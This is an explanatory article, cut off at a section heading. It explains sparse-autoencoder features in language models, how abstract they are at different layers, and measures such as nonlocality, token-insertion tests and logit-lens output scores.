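# How abstract a language model's features are at different depths, and how to follow a feature from layer to layer

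## What is a residual-stream feature, and how does it depend on the layer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The text passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and after each layer the model's working state is a long list of numbers that a person cannot interpret directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, have found ways to split that state into simpler components called *features*. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a surname, legal language or a bug in code.

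In a common account of how features vary with depth, early features respond to particular words or word fragments in the input. Middle features are the most abstract and respond to a meaning however it is worded. Late features are again specific to a word, the one the model is about to write.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the heuristic that the middle layers have the "richest feature structure" while late ones grow "task-specific". Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports, from measurements, that coherent concepts appear only after an initial band of layers, and that in the final layers they give way to content closer to what the model is about to output. Whether this pattern holds for features in general depends on what exactly a feature is.

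### From tokens to a prediction

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. Each layer then adds to the vector at each token position, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: at each position it computes a weight for every position up to that point, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a larger size, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. If $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer $k$, and $h_0$ is the embedding, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

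$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

Each layer only adds to the stream, so what layer 3 added is still there at layer 30 unless a later layer has added a vector that cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ to get one score (a *logit*) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

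So the residual stream starts as little more than the identity of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. It is therefore unsurprising that, at least roughly, early and late features are mostly about tokens. But we can't infer from the architecture how many layers this holds for at each end, or what happens in between.

### Splitting an activation into features

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are poor units of meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The network can do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little, as long as few features are active at once. To recover these directions, they trained a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network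 that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, an SAE takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It gives every dictionary entry a score, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The second is the decoder, which adds up the columns of $W_{dec}$, each weighted by its score, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A *feature* is one entry of the dictionary (many papers call it a latent), its score on a given token is its *activation*, and its column of $W_{dec}$ is its *decoder direction*. Training minimises

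$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second charges a price $\lambda$ for every active feature.

Versions of the SAE differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues used a plain ReLU, which zeroes negative scores, and penalised the sum of the activations rather than the number of nonzero ones. Top-k SAEs keep only the $k$ largest scores. McDougall and colleagues used a JumpReLU, which zeroes every score below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature.

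A toy case shows the parts at work. Take an activation with three coordinates, $x = (3,\ 1.2,\ 1.7)$, and a dictionary of four features with decoder directions

- $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$
- $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$
- $d_3 = (0, 1, 0)$
- $d_4 = (0, 0, 1)$

Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, with no biases and a threshold of 1.8 for every feature. The four scores are the dot products of $x$ with the directions: 3, 2.08, 1.2 and 1.7. Only the first two pass the threshold, so the reconstruction is $3d_1 + 2.08d_2 = (3,\ 1.248,\ 1.664)$, with a squared error of 0.0036. The combination $3d_1 + 1.2d_3 + 1.7d_4$ gives $x$ exactly but uses three features. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ per active feature, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.03 and the approximate one 0.0236, so training favours the approximate one. If feature 1 fires on legal language and feature 2 on surnames, we can interpret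 the activation as "a surname in a legal text".

Real reconstructions are less accurate. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

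### Why a feature's number means nothing in the next layer

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, partly to limit the number of parameters. McDougall and colleagues point out that the parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers in a dictionary that spans several layers and lets a feature help reconstruct many of them.

Because the dictionaries are trained separately, their feature numbers don't correspond across layers. In the toy example, swapping features 1 and 2, along with their encoder rows, would leave every reconstruction and every loss unchanged, so the order is arbitrary, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Feature 500 in layer 10 might fire on French text, while feature 500 in layer 11 fires on closing brackets. If the French feature has a counterpart in layer 11, it could be number 31,207.

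Features in layer 10 should have counterparts in layer 11, because layer 11 receives everything layer 10 held and only adds to it. When McDougall and colleagues built multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, they had the problem of repeatedly picking up features from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. Finding these pairs is a matching problem. Crosscoders are meant to avoid it by training one dictionary on several layers at once.

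### Depth and the growth of the stream

The same layer number can correspond to different depths in different models. Layer 12 is halfway through a model with 24 layers but less than a fifth of the way through one with 64. Comparisons across models therefore use *relative depth*, a layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers. McDougall and colleagues chose layers for their crosscoders this way, at 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through each model. These were layers 5, 9, 12 and 15 in the smallest model and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the largest. Matching layers by relative depth is a convention, and two models may not do the same kind of processing at the same relative depth.

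The length, or *norm*, of the residual stream also changes along the way. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe growth of several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the last layers. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, trace it to the addition itself. Adding an update $u$ to a stream $h$ gives

$$\|h + u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot u,$$

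so the stream gets longer even when the update is at right angles to it, and only updates that keep pointing backwards would stop the growth. A long stream is harder to turn. An update of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 10 rotates it by 45 degrees; the same update to a stream of length 100 rotates it by less than 6.

Rotation matters most because in most current models each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream. The computation therefore depends on the stream's direction "far more than on its scale" (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). A feature with an activation of 50 may thus be a large part of the state in an early layer and a small part in a late one. McDougall and colleagues rescale each layer's activations to a common size during training, but then fold the scale back into the finished SAE, so raw activation values from different layers are not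 comparable.

After normalising its input, each layer multiplies it by a learned vector of gains. Srivastava and Kanan found, across 16 models from nine families, that these gains change steadily in size and direction from layer to layer. In Llama-2 7B, the gains for about 99% of the dimensions follow a shared trend in size, which mostly preserves the input's direction. The remaining dimensions account for the change in direction.

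### Reading a direction as words

A direction in the residual stream has the same number of coordinates as the final state, so one can multiply it by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens come out on top. This is the *logit lens*. Applied to a whole hidden state it amounts to skipping all the remaining layers:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

Applying the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction gives the tokens that the feature promotes directly through the residual stream. This omits the feature's effects through later layers, which are small for a feature near the end of the model but may be nearly the whole effect of a feature near the beginning.

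*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports other faults in the logit lens. The logit lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the *input* token in more than half the layers. Using it to test whether early layers are about input tokens would therefore give a positive result in those two models, and it would be hard to tell how much of that result came from the lens itself.

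The underlying trouble is what they call representational drift: the same information can lie along different directions at different depths. Their correction, the *tuned lens*, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer that translate its states into the coordinates of the last one:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts each layer's translator to bring the resulting distribution over tokens as close as possible to the model's final output. In Pythia 12B, a translator fitted to one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little loss, and the loss was larger where the statistics of the two layers' states differed more. Only nearby layers, then, nearly share a coordinate system, so following a feature by comparing directions is less reliable across distant layers.

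The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to show where the model will end up, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can hide the intermediate steps. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a small change at one layer affects the tokens the model produces then or later, averaged over many texts. It gave readable results in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the LessWrong post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, it did worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

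### What makes a feature fire, and what it does

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream lowered the score of the token "s", as in "let's", more than that of any other token. The feature's *input side* is whatever makes it fire, here the apostrophe, and its *output side* is what its direction does to later layers and to the prediction, here its effect on "s". Other apostrophe features in the same dictionary fire in different contexts, such as before the "ll" of "they'll".

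The apostrophe feature is narrow both in what activates it and in what it affects, but a feature can be narrow in one and broad in the other. In a model that reasons aloud before it answers, one feature might activate on any form of uncertainty, from "I'm not sure" to a sum that doesn't add up, and influence much of what follows. Another might have only one visible effect, raising the probability of the word "Wait". A single feature could even have the first one's broad trigger and the second one's narrow effect.

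The usual account of depth is loose because it describes early features by their inputs and late features by their outputs. If late features fire on abstract situations and each promotes one token, the account is right about their outputs, but the inputs they respond to have not become less abstract.

Measurements of features also depend on whether we explain a feature by its inputs or by its effect on the output. Cunningham and colleagues scored their features by having a language model describe the texts on which a feature fires and then predict its activations from the description. The advantage of SAE features over those from older methods shrank with depth and almost vanished in the final layer. SAEs may work less well there, but they also note that late features are often best explained by their effect on the output, which this scoring method doesn't measure.

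### Dictionaries for every layer

Until the middle of 2024, hardly anyone could check the account directly in a larger model, because the SAEs for such models mostly covered a single layer. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because they thought abstract features were likely to be there. They found some, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that fires on both images and mentions of the bridge. Because they studied only one layer, they could not tell whether other layers had fewer abstract features.

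Several public sets of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) now cover whole models. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, more than 400 SAEs that together cover every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Llama Scope followed the same year for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, at three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which have 24 to 64 layers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs at the same three places as Gemma Scope 2 for every layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, and for some layers of the 8B model.

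The dictionaries within one of these sets are similar enough to compare. *Qwen-Scope*, for instance, gives every layer of a dense (single-network) model a dictionary 16 times as wide as the residual stream, so a difference between layer 5 and layer 25 cannot come from dictionary size alone. But the same width may still affect layers differently. Barez and colleagues report that people have typically used dictionaries 2 to 4 times the stream's width for early layers and 8 to 16 times for late ones. If early layers do hold fewer distinct features, a dictionary 16 times the stream's width could split those features more finely than it splits features in later layers, and finely split features tend to look more like single tokens.

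## How can an abstract feature be told from a token-bound one?

A feature is *token-bound* if one token or short string explains it, either in the input or in the predicted output. It is *abstract* if it follows a meaning or a situation across different wordings. To test whether abstraction changes with depth, researchers have to place thousands of features per layer on a scale between the two. That is too many to place by hand, so they use automatic measures, which can give different results for the same feature.

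### Descriptions written by a language model

Researchers still usually interpret features as Cunningham and colleagues did, by having a language model write descriptions of them. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, has such descriptions for millions of them. But a feature isn't necessarily abstract just because its description sounds abstract.

However, these descriptions are often too broad. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature in Gemma-2-9B that fires on code in the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia's description was about coding syntax and web development in general. A sentence about an HTML template, written to fit that description, did not activate the feature, while a sentence about Dart's core library gave an activation of 135.5. "Generative accuracy" measures how well texts written from a description trigger the feature.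 At one layer of the same model, it was only 21% for the default descriptions, about 40% for descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 46% for those by a model trained specifically for the task. An overly broad description makes a narrow feature look abstract, so these errors would not simply cancel out in an average over a layer.

Keeping only the descriptions that score well does not help much either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. To score a description, they gave a language model texts with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks fitted the description. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model. A random network has learned no abstractions, but its SAE still finds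 features that fire on one or a few tokens, and such features are easy to describe. A high score is therefore evidence that a feature can be described, but little evidence of how abstract it is.

### Counting tokens

A more direct check is to look at which tokens a feature fires on. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, take the 20 token occurrences that activate a feature most strongly and compute two numbers. The *gap ratio* is $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations. The *lexical purity* is the most frequent token's share of the 20 occurrences, counting variants such as capitalised forms as the same token. If the top activations are 10 and 6 and 14 of the 20 occurrences are "Robert", the gap ratio is 0.4 and the purity is 0.7. They call a feature single-token if the gap ratio is at least 0.3,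 the purity is at least 0.6, and the token is a complete word.

In GPT-2 small, 364 features met all three conditions. The Neuronpedia description contained the top token for only 64% of them, so descriptions often omit the word even when a feature is clearly tied to one.

Counts of single-token features depend on the type of SAE. The same test found almost none in Llama Scope, because a conversion between activation functions had changed the distribution of activations. When Cho and colleagues compared decoder directions with token embeddings instead, they found 2,872 single-token features across the 32 layers. Anyone comparing Llama with Gemma by the first test would have mistaken a property of the SAEs for a property of the models.

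A softer version replaces the cutoffs with an entropy. Heap and colleagues add up a feature's activation on each distinct token and compute how spread out the total is across tokens. A feature that fires equally on eight different words gets 3 bits, and one that fires only on "Robert" gets 0. This gives sensible results for synonyms, but it ignores context. Suppose a feature fires only on full stops that end an admission of doubt. Its entropy is zero, even though its activation depends on the meaning of the preceding text.

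A language model can also judge the feature under stricter rules. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the judge is given ten strong activations of a feature and must consider a surface explanation, such as a fixed phrase, a name or a piece of markup. The feature counts as conceptual only if one concept is the best explanation for at least six of the ten and no surface rule alone is enough. These rules remove some of the bias towards grand descriptions, but the method still relies on the texts where the feature fires and doesn't test what happens if someone changes them.

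### Feature nonlocality

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a measure that needs neither a judge nor labelled texts. They ask how many of the preceding tokens affect a feature's activation. Let $x_t$ be the input embedding at position $t$, and $z_a(T)$ the activation of feature $a$ at position $T$, where it fires. The influence of position $t$ is the squared length of the gradient:

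$$J_a(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial z_a(T)}{\partial x_t} \right\|^2.$$

This is large if a small change to the embedding at $t$ would change the activation a lot. Dividing by the total turns the influences into shares that sum to one, and *feature nonlocality* is the entropy of these shares in bits:

$$p_a(t) = \frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t' \le T} J_a(t')}, \qquad H_a = -\sum_{t \le T} p_a(t)\,\log_2 p_a(t).$$

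If all the influence comes from one position, its share is 1 and the nonlocality is 0 bits. If eight positions have equal influence, each share is 1/8 and the nonlocality is $8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 = 3$ bits. If the firing token has half the influence and eight earlier tokens split the rest equally, the nonlocality is 2.5 bits. Squaring the gradient gives more weight to the strongest positions. For example, two tokens with gradients of length 3 and 1 get shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so the nonlocality is only 0.47 bits.

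Lin and colleagues usually take the 32 strongest firings of a feature in a body of text, compute the entropy for each over a 128-token window, and average the results. The maximum is 7 bits. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" has an average entropy of about 1 bit, one that fires on words introducing relative clauses has about 3 bits, and one for expressions of uncertainty has about 5.

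The measure separates features that automatic descriptions run together. These four are from the same layer:

| Neuronpedia description | Nonlocality (bits) |
|---|---|
| "conditional language and uncertainty expressions" | 5.09 |
| "conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty or potential outcomes" | 3.36 |
| "conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty" | 3.20 |
| "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes" | 1.44 |

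A plausible reading is that the feature at the bottom fires on a word like "might", while the one at the top depends on a whole passage. Lin and colleagues make the same point with "beauty", where one feature may fire on the word and another on a description of a beautiful scene. Features with similar decoder directions, by contrast, tended to have similar nonlocality even when their descriptions had little in common.

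A useful measure should also give similar results on different kinds of text. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features per layer by nonlocality on Wikipedia articles, school mathematics problems and Python code, and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. In Gemma-2-2B the correlation fell from 0.92 at layer 5 to 0.71 at layer 20. Agreement was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the average correlation between pairs of corpora was 0.40 to 0.61. Noise explains only part of this, since comparing two halves of the same corpus showed that correlations of 0.76 to 0.90 were possible. In Llama at least, a feature's measured nonlocality depends partly on the text used.

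### Inserting trigger words and changing the wording

Whether nonlocality has anything to do with abstraction is a separate matter. To find out, Lin and colleagues compared it with two tests that interfere with the text directly. Both come from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

Ma and colleagues were responding to a common way of finding "reasoning features", which is to run a model on texts with worked-out reasoning and on ordinary texts, then pick the features whose activations differ most. But reasoning texts also contain more of certain words, such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that only detects "wait" could be picked as a reasoning feature.

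They give a theoretical reason to expect such features. Suppose reasoning texts share a fixed cue of size 3 along one direction, and the rest of the reasoning, also of overall size 3, is spread randomly over 100 other directions because people word their reasoning differently. Each of those directions then typically carries only about 0.3. An older kind of sparsity penalty, applied to the sum of the activations, shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. If that amount is 0.5, the cue keeps 69% of its squared size and the varied part keeps about 3%, so the SAE retains the cue and loses most of the reasoning. The model is idealised, since it takes the dictionary as given instead of modelling how an SAE learns one, but it shows why sparsity could favour token-bound features even if the network itself represents something richer.

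The experiments used the 100 features with the largest differences in each of 22 configurations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The *token-insertion test* took the words and short phrases that activated a feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. The insertion methods included placing three words at the start, scattering them, and inserting them with the words that usually come before them. If a feature tracks reasoning, these insertions should hardly change its activation.

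They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average activations with and without the insertion, divided by the standard deviation of the activations. They called a feature token-driven if $d$ was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was between 0.5 and 0.8, weakly token-driven if it was between 0.2 and 0.5, and context-dependent if it was below 0.2. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into the first three groups. In the configurations for their main models, the first group alone made up 23% to 66% of features.

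These numbers probably overstate how many features are purely lexical. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the insertion method that had the largest effect, and a $d$ of 0.2 is small. Inserting a phrase can also insert some of its meaning, so a feature for doubt should respond to "but wait, is that right?" in the middle of a news article.

The *paraphrase test* was run on the features that survived. Gemini 3 Pro examined what activated a feature, proposed a pattern to explain it, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should still activate the feature, which counted if the activation exceeded half the maximum on the original reasoning texts. The second was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The test ran for up to ten rounds and ended early once Gemini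 had produced three of each kind.

None of the 248 features tested met the criterion for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given". This is strong evidence that a contrast between two sets of texts doesn't prove a feature is abstract. However, the criterion was very strict. Three failures found by a capable adversary show that a feature is not a perfect detector, but they are little indication of how often it fails on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning might be distributed over many features, which a test of single features can't rule out.

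### How far nonlocality agrees with these tests

Lin and colleagues repeated the token-insertion test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to reason at length, and got almost the same classification as in the original test. Features with higher nonlocality responded less to inserted words, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.46 across four layers. In random pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality 73 to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

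That is enough to compare averages over many features, but not to label a single one. The two groups differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits on average, and even the token-driven features averaged more than 4 bits, which is higher than the relative-clause feature in Gemma-2-2B. So no fixed number of bits separates abstract features from token-bound ones, and comparisons are safest within one model, one set of SAEs and one body of text.

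Lin and colleagues find a correlation of +0.27 between a feature's nonlocality and its robustness to paraphrase, which is the expected sign if nonlocality measures abstraction. They define the quantity as robustness in the body of the paper, but their introduction misleadingly labels it "paraphrase FN", meaning false negatives, the cases where a feature stops firing on a paraphrase. Read literally, that label would mean that features with higher nonlocality fail the test more often, which would count against nonlocality as a measure of abstraction.

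To get this robustness score, they first compute the share of the activation that remains after a change to the text:

$$R(z) = \frac{z - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}},$$

where $z_{\text{orig}}$ is the activation on the original and $z_{\text{base}}$ the activation on an unrelated text. The score is the median of $R$ for paraphrases minus its median for versions with the same tokens in shuffled order. A detector for "wait" keeps firing when someone shuffles the words and stops when a paraphrase drops the word, so its score is negative. A feature that keeps 70% of its activation under paraphrase and 40% under shuffling gets 0.3.

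The correlation is weak (96 features, $p = 0.011$), and the subtraction makes it harder to interpret. A feature can score high because it survives paraphrasing or because shuffling the words easily disrupts it. One that keeps 90% under paraphrasing and 60% under shuffling scores 0.3, the same as one that keeps 40% and 10%. Shuffling probably disrupts features more when they depend on many tokens, and that alone could produce some of the correlation. The token-insertion test is therefore better evidence for nonlocality, although it too covers only candidate reasoning features in one model.

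### Wide reach without abstraction, and abstraction without wide reach

Nonlocality measures how much context a feature depends on. This often goes together with abstraction, but the two can come apart.

Features that track position in a text are one such case. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some track the distance from the last full stop, the start of the paragraph or the start of the text. The paragraph features ignored extra line breaks used only for formatting, so they don't just detect the newline character. A feature that estimates position within a sentence could depend a little on every token since the last full stop. If 16 tokens had equal influence, the entropy of that influence would be 4 bits, even though the feature represents only a count and no meaning.

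Nonlocality can correctly rank a copying feature low even when the copied text is far back. When a text has mentioned a "circuit board" and the word "circuit" comes up again, models often predict "board" by attending to the earlier phrase. This is called induction, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports features for it, including one for "board" as the next token. The earlier phrase may be hundreds of tokens back, but nonlocality is an entropy, so it depends on how many positions influence the feature, not on how far away they are. If the feature depends equally on the current "circuit" and the two words of the earlier phrase, its nonlocality is only $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. The feature would look abstract only if influence on it were spread over much of the passage in between.

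A feature can also respond to one concept in many wordings while depending almost entirely on the current word. In the layer that Lin and colleagues examined most closely, a feature described as responding to expressions of approval has a nonlocality of 1.55 bits, and one for "best" or "optimal" has 1.53. If these descriptions are right, the features generalise over words but need almost no context. Their nonlocality is close to that of the "Robert" feature, but the entropy over distinct tokens would distinguish them from it. It makes sense to use both measures, since nonlocality detects variety of context and the entropy detects variety of wording.

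A feature can also have a nonlocality of zero bits for a trivial reason. Lin and colleagues looked at 25 features that an earlier study had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in harmless-looking text. Of these, 21 had a nonlocality of 0 because they fired almost only on the first token of a prompt, where there is no earlier context to depend on. Steering with these 21 alone raised the defence rate against a new type of attack from 51% to 91%, compared with 63% for a random direction of the same strength and 50% for the four features that did depend on content. So the useful features mark the beginning of the text and don't recognise harm. The audit worked well here, but any feature that fires on the first token would have a nonlocality of 0 there because of its position alone.

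Some features don't fit the distinction because they aren't bound to a token but also don't keep one meaning across texts. Sun and colleagues found pairs of features with opposite directions that seem to take on a different meaning in each text. In one text, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. When they steered along this pair, a language model judged 4% of the results unclear when comparing them with examples from the same text, and 71% when comparing them with examples from other texts. Such features may act more like storage slots for the current topic.

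### Measuring what a feature does

All of these measures concern a feature's inputs. The simplest output measure applies the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a method that amplifies the feature on 32 random text snippets and records which tokens' scores rise or fall most. Amplifying takes more computation, but it includes effects that pass through later layers.

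One of their examples is a feature that fires on texts about business and competition and promotes words about war. Neither the texts nor the words explain the feature alone, but together they suggest "trade war" or "bidding war". They also tested the descriptions by steering. A judge saw three sets of generated text, only one of which was steered with the described feature, and had to pick the set that matched the description. For residual-stream features of Gemma-2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts and 55 to 57% of the time with descriptions based on outputs. Chance is 33%, so neither kind of description captures a feature's effect very well.

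Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turn the two sides into scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for the feature. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked token from the list. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

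$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p.$$

Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma-2-2B, a layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

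Neither score measures abstraction. An input score of 0 means only that a feature fires on different words from those it promotes, so the "hair" feature might respond to descriptions of people in general or just to the word "blonde". The output score misses effects that occur only in particular contexts or appear many tokens later, as a plan's effects would be expected to. Many features in the middle layers score low on both, but this doesn't mean they do nothing.

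A feature can also be examined without running the model on text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding to see which inputs would activate it. They also compare its decoder direction with the unembedding, as in the logit lens. They then check whether the top ten tokens have similar spellings, whether they have similar embeddings, and whether a few tokens dominate the scores. They call features that pass all three checks "semantic", which is misleading because a token-bound feature would produce a list like "http", "HTTP" and "https".

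Deleting features from the model's state confirmed the output side. In 88 to 100% of pairs, deleting a feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more than deleting a comparable feature that had not. The evidence for the input side is weaker, because the comparison uses raw embeddings and ignores whatever attention has brought in from other positions. In Gemma-2, the embedding and unembedding are also the same matrix, and the SAEs' encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions, so the two comparisons give nearly the same result and can hardly separate input from output. Llama-3.1-8B is better suited to separating them because its two matrices are different.

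Even a feature's effect on its own token can depend on the SAE. When Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features, the corresponding token's score usually fell. But with Llama Scope, the token nearly always came back to within twice its previous rank, apparently because other features carried the same information.

A feature that promotes no recognisable group of tokens isn't necessarily abstract. Liu and Deng identified features that mainly affect which tokens the next layer attends to. In the median pair, deleting a feature that directs a token's own attention changed that token's attention pattern at least 43 times as much as deleting a comparison feature. Sun and colleagues found other features whose top tokens are uninterpretable and which instead affect how confident the model's prediction is. They also found features near the end of the model that promote almost any token beginning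 with a given letter, such as R, and so are tied to spelling rather than to a single token or a meaning.

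## Do features grow more abstract from the early to the middle layers?

The claim that features grow more abstract towards the middle of a model can mean that they depend on more of the preceding text, that they respond to one meaning across different wordings, or that human readers find them higher-level. These properties often occur together, but not always. For example, a feature for a name that spans three tokens depends on more context than a feature for a one-token name, but we wouldn't call it more abstract. The evidence that features depend on more context is much better than the evidence for the other two claims.

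### BERT in 2021 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

The idea that a feature's level of abstraction depends on its depth is older than current SAEs. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a single sparse dictionary on all 12 layers of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Sharing one dictionary across layers let them follow each element through the model. They averaged each element's 1,000 largest activations at every layer and identified the layer where this average peaked.

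Elements that peaked early mostly separated the senses of a word. One fires on the word "left". At layer 0, its strongest activations are on a mix of the verb, the direction and the political wing, but by layer 4 nearly all of them are on the verb. A classifier using only this element's activation at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. Elements that peaked after layer 6 responded to patterns in phrases and sentences. A few responded to the structure of a longer passage, such as the opening of a biography or the repetition of any string.

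For some of the sentence-level elements, Yun and colleagues also counted how many of the 200 strongest activations fitted the pattern at each of four layers:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A list of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| An institution with its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
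| A measurement converted in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

The table shows that some patterns take many layers to form, but they don't form in order of abstraction. "Something unfortunate happened" is the most abstract of the four and is almost complete at layer 4. Converting inches to centimetres in brackets, a typographic convention, appears only at layer 8. The conversion pattern more likely forms late because it has more parts to combine. In layers 4 and 6, the same element already fired on numbers and brackets unrelated to units.

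These are also hand-picked examples, and Yun and colleagues had to read the texts to separate sentence-level from long-range elements, since both peaked at similar depths. Findings from BERT may not fully apply to current models, because BERT can use the words after a token and doesn't have to predict the next token.

By 2024, the expectation that middle layers hold more abstract features was influencing which layers researchers studied. It was one reason Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They studied the residual stream rather than the MLP layers because it is smaller, so training a sparse autoencoder on it takes less compute, and because they hoped to avoid features spread over several layers.

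Templeton and colleagues found features that generalise widely. One fires on transport links such as bridges, tunnels and an aqueduct. Another responds both to code with a security flaw and to prose about security flaws. Many features respond to the same concept in several languages, and some respond to pictures of it, although the SAEs had seen only text during training. But the team chose the first features they examined because they were easy to interpret, and they studied only one layer, so their results can't show whether features grow more abstract with depth.

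### Dependence on context, layer by layer

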